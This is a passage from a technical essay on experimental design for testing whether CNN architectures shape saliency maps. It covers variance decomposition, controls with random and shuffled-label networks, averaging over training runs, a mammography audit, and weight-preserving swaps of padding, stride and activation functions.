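Rank correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks. Rescale the ranks in each map to mean 0 and variance 1, and let μ_A be the average of these rescaled maps over many runs of architecture A. For two architectures and maps with n cells, the differences in the three rows are

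$$G_{T}=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mu_A^{T}-\mu_B^{T}\rVert^2,\qquad G_{R}=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mu_A^{R}-\mu_B^{R}\rVert^2$$

$$H=\frac{1}{2n}\,(\mu_A^{T}-\mu_B^{T})\cdot(\mu_A^{R}-\mu_B^{R})$$

where T stands for trained and R for random. G measures how far apart the two architectures' average maps are. H measures whether they are apart in the same places before and after training. Dividing H by the geometric mean of the two effects gives a number between −1 and 1:

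$$\kappa=\frac{H}{\sqrt{G_T\,G_R}}=\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.20\times 0.20}}=0.5$$

A κ of 1 would mean that training preserved the pattern exactly, 0 that the trained difference is unrelated to the untrained one, and −1 that training reversed it. At 0.5, the untrained pattern is present at half its strength. Because G is a squared distance, that pattern contributes a quarter of the trained effect. So 0.05 of the trained 0.20 was there before training, and training created the other 0.15.

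The weight-randomisation test alone would have produced only one of these numbers, the 0.15 between a trained network and a random one of the same architecture. That looks like a clear pass, and it would have given no evidence of an architecture effect.

The networks trained on shuffled labels help to show whether the change depends on correct labels. Suppose their architecture effect is also 0.20, and they match true-label networks at 0.36 when the architecture is the same and at 0.20 when it differs. Then H is 0.16 and κ is 0.8. Most of the change in pattern would have happened without correct labels, which suggests that the architectures adapt differently to the images. If κ were still 0.5, the correct labels would be the more likely cause.

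### Averaging over runs

In the same invented figures, two VGGs agree at only 0.60, and a VGG and a ResNet agree at 0.40. Ordinary variation between runs therefore accounts for two thirds of the disagreement between the VGG and the ResNet (0.40 of 0.60). An experiment with only one VGG and one ResNet would produce only the 0.40, so all of that disagreement could be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

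Noise can also hide an effect, if a study averages the maps on one side of the comparison and not on the other. Averaging ten runs cuts the part that varies between runs from 0.40 to 0.04, so the average VGG map and the average ResNet map correlate at about

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.20+0.04}\approx 0.63$$

The fair comparison for that correlation is with two averages of ten different VGGs each, which would correlate at 0.60/0.64, or about 0.94. Comparing it with the 0.60 between two single VGGs, which it slightly exceeds, makes the architecture effect seem to have vanished.

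Re Depaolini and Hasson made this kind of mixed comparison. They correlated single maps within each architecture, but averaged ten maps before comparing architectures. In their case the imbalance makes the conclusion safer, because it raises the agreement between architectures, and they still found much less of it than within an architecture, where the Grad-CAM correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99. (Their ten versions shared a frozen network, which inflates those values for a different reason.)

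The number of runs needed depends on the method. Averaging the maps from n networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for the 30 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained. Their ResNet18 had a ratio of 0.59 for input gradients on Imagenette, which ten runs would raise to about 1.9. Two independent averages of ten maps would have an expected cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.26 for two single maps. ResNet101, with a ratio of 0.44, would need about 18 runs to reach 1.9.

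### Controls that need no trained network

Averaging over runs doesn't remove patterns that every run shares, such as the outlines in the photograph or a bias toward the middle of the image. Some simple controls can identify these patterns.

An edge detector makes a map from the photograph alone. Adebayo and colleagues used one because several saliency methods produce maps that resemble its output. If r_AB is the correlation between two networks' maps, and r_AE and r_BE are their correlations with the edge map, the part that edges don't explain is the partial correlation

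$$r_{AB\cdot E}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AE}\,r_{BE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{BE}^2)}}$$

If two saliency maps correlate at 0.40 and each correlates at 0.50 with the image's edges, their partial correlation controlling for edges is 0.20. Half of the apparent agreement comes from both maps following the same edges. One architecture might also follow edges more closely than another. That would be a real architecture effect, and the control would show that it comes from sensitivity to edges.

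A central blob that is the same for every image serves as a control for centre bias. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* reports that saliency maps from untrained convolutional networks favour the centre even when the input is noise, which makes this control important. The blob is also a baseline for testing how well maps locate objects.

The third control compares maps of different images. Suppose, again with invented figures, that maps from two random networks have a similarity of 0.24 when the networks share an architecture and 0.06 when they don't, even though each network is given a different photograph. The difference is 0.18, so nearly all of the 0.20 found with the same photograph comes from a fixed pattern that does not depend on the image. A centre bias or a coarse grid would produce such a pattern. Trained networks might give quite different results, so they would be worth testing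 too.

### A real case: the mammography audit

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined whether saliency maps for breast-cancer classifiers locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The audit used 1,345 X-ray views of malignant lesions from 751 patients. It covered three convolutional architectures (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T), each trained on five overlapping parts of the data, and three saliency methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one window at a time and records the fall in the output.

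The main score is the ratio of saliency per pixel inside the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast, expressed in bits (log base 2), so a drop of one bit halves the ratio. Before any adjustment, every method did worse in dense breasts.

| Map | Gap, dense minus non-dense |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 bits |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits |
| Image-only map | −0.44 bits |

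The image-only map subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the X-ray from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It uses no classifier, yet it still had a gap of 0.44 bits. So about half of Grad-CAM's gap could be explained by lesions being harder to see. After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the image-only map's.

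Jaheen found no density gap in networks with random weights, using Grad-CAM on all the classifiers and integrated gradients on ResNet-50. The trained networks' gap was significantly larger in both cases, so the gap requires learned weights. The random networks test whether the architecture alone produces the gap, which the image-only map can't do, but the image-only map is still needed to show how much of the trained gap the image would explain.

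The audit also shows why architectures should be compared using more than one training seed. After adjustment for the kinds of lesions in each group, occlusion's gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet, −0.52 for ConvNeXt and −0.07 for ResNet-50, but these figures come from one seed and nobody has yet repeated them. For Grad-CAM, Jaheen trained with two more seeds, and the adjusted gaps varied as much between seeds as between architectures, with a standard deviation of 0.19 bits for each. EfficientNet's Grad-CAM gap was negative with every seed, at −0.25 to −0.41 bits, so its architecture may have a real effect.

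### Four architectures are four cases

Jaheen's confidence intervals come from resampling patients, because two views of the same breast are not independent evidence about density. Similarly, a comparison of architectures needs to resample trained networks, because 500 maps from one trained VGG are not independent evidence about the VGG architecture.

Take some property of the maps, such as coarseness, and compare its mean for two architectures on the same N images with R runs each. If σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_int the part that varies with both run and image, the standard error of the difference is

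$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{RN}\right)}$$

With invented values of 0.05 and 0.20, one run and 500 images give 0.072. Increasing the number of images to 50,000 lowers this only to 0.071, while using ten runs with the original 500 images lowers it to 0.023.

Pairs of networks are not independent cases either, because each run appears in several pairs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and each run appears in nine of them. A permutation test accounts for this by reassigning the networks to the two architectures in every possible way and counting how often the effect is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per architecture there are only ten distinct reassignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four runs per architecture it is 0.029. With ten there are more than 92,000 reassignments, so the smallest possible p-value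 is no longer a practical limit.

All of this supports a conclusion about VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as designs. A conclusion about skip connections in general needs more architectures, not just more runs. Of the four in this experiment, ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections, while VGG and the basic SqueezeNet don't. Four architectures form six possible pairs, so ResNet and DenseNet would have the two highest scores by luck one time in six. ResNet and DenseNet also share a type of classifier head and a 7×7 grid, which could just as well be the cause of higher scores.

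A good first table in any study of saliency maps would split the variance in results among architectures, seeds and points in training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same split, with variants in place of architectures, to tests for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features inside a network. It covers four variants, each trained with three seeds and scored at nine points in training. That makes 108 observations per test, but still only four variants. For two of the standard scores, the variants accounted for just 9 and 10 per cent of the variance.

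### Changing one part and keeping the weights

Comparing four architectures can't show which part of a design matters, so an experiment has to change the parts one at a time. Keeping the weights fixed would be cleanest, but VGG's weights can't be moved to ResNet because the filters have different shapes, the layers don't correspond, and ResNet has no equivalent of VGG's large fully connected layers.

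Researchers can change the padding mode, the stride, the type of pooling or the activation function and keep every weight, because these parts of the architecture contain no weights themselves. For example, a 3×3 filter can keep the same weights whether the padding is zeros or a reflection of the image, whether the stride is 1 or 2, and whether ReLU or softplus follows it.

With random weights this is an almost ideal test. Each random network serves as its own comparison, so variation between draws largely drops out, and there is no accuracy to lose. In a trained network, the weights have adapted to the old design. Let m(w_A, B) be some property of the maps when weights trained with design A run with design B. The total difference between the two designs then splits into two parts:

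$$m(w_B,B)-m(w_A,A)=\underbrace{m(w_A,B)-m(w_A,A)}_{\text{design, at fixed weights}}+\underbrace{m(w_B,B)-m(w_A,B)}_{\text{adaptation of the weights}}$$

The first part is informative only if the network still works after the swap, and how well it works varies a lot. Liu and colleagues replaced zero padding with a version that scales up the filter's output at the border to make up for the missing inputs, by 9/6 along an edge and 9/4 in a corner. A ResNet-50 trained with zero padding lost about 16 points of accuracy when switched to the scaled version, while one trained with the scaled version lost under one point when switched to zeros. It makes sense to run the swap in the direction that loses less accuracy.

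The effect of strides can be tested without changing the weights by using the forward method of Herdt and colleagues, which averages over shifted inputs. This method lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by 20 points, but ResNet-50's fell only from 76.2 to 73.0 per cent. A change in ResNet-50's saliency maps would therefore be evidence that strides affect them, whereas a change in ResNet-34's might only reflect the network's failure to work properly.

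Replacing ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^{βx})/β, changes the activation function by an adjustable amount. The two functions differ by at most ln 2/β, which is 0.007 for β = 100 and 0.69 for β = 1. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), replacing ReLU with large-β softplus hardly changed a network's input-gradient maps. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) relies on this similarity to compute second derivatives, which ReLU doesn't provide. So a swap with a large β reveals little about the effect of the activation function, and one with a small β may ruin the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining, but their result therefore also includes the effect of the weights adapting.

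Each swap must change only one thing. As *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020) points out, removing the padding from VGG-16 also shrinks its feature maps. For a 224-pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer would have a 2×2 grid instead of 14×14, so any effect on the saliency maps could come from the lost resolution. Using reflection padding keeps the feature maps the same size.

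The swap also needs a control, because almost any modification changes a trained network's behaviour somewhat. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) built one in *Padding Aware Neurons*. They identified 81 filters in a pretrained ResNet-50, 2 per cent of those examined, that respond distinctively to the zeros at the border, and switched only these to reflection padding. As a control, they switched 81 other filters, chosen at random but spread over the layers in the same way.

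For each photograph, they added up the changes in all the logits. When they switched the border filters, the total change was about 4 units for the 5,000th most affected photograph. When they switched the random filters, only 13 photographs changed that much, so the effect is specific to filters that detect the border. However, only 67 of the 5,000 most affected photographs got a different label. They did not compute saliency maps, but their four networks (original, all filters switched, border filters switched, random filters switched) would be very good for testing where centre bias comes from.

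An experiment can also swap a layer in the backward pass alone. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) explains that replacing ReLU or max pooling in the forward pass changes the network's function, while softening only the backward pass leaves every activation and prediction unchanged. A backward-only swap can therefore show how the saliency method handles a layer, but not how the layer affects what the network computes.

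### Results for and against an architecture effect

It helps to decide before the experiment how small an effect would count as none. A non-significant result isn't enough to show that there is no effect, since a study with three runs could hardly detect one. Jaheen set a margin of 0.5 bits in advance and treated a gap as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lay within that margin. For rank correlations, a margin of 0.05 might be reasonable.

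| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Maps agree more within than between architectures in all three states, and κ is high | For an effect that is built into the design and persists after training |
| The same, but κ is near zero | For an effect in each state, but against the untrained one persisting |
| The difference appears only with random weights | For an effect that training removes |
| The difference appears only with true labels | For architectures learning to use different evidence |
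| Agreement within and between architectures differs by less than the margin | Against an effect on where the maps score high, though texture may still differ |
| The difference disappears on a common grid | Against anything beyond resolution |
| The difference appears with Grad-CAM but not with RISE or the input gradient | For an effect of how the method uses the layers, against a difference in function |
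| A swap at fixed weights changes the maps and a matched control swap doesn't | For that particular part of the design |

The results could easily differ between pairs of architectures. If VGG's maps differed from those of the other three architectures, which were similar to one another, the average over all six pairs would suggest a modest effect of architecture in general, even though the effect was specific to VGG. The first suspect would be VGG's fully connected head, and a simple test would be to replace it with global average pooling in a new set of runs.
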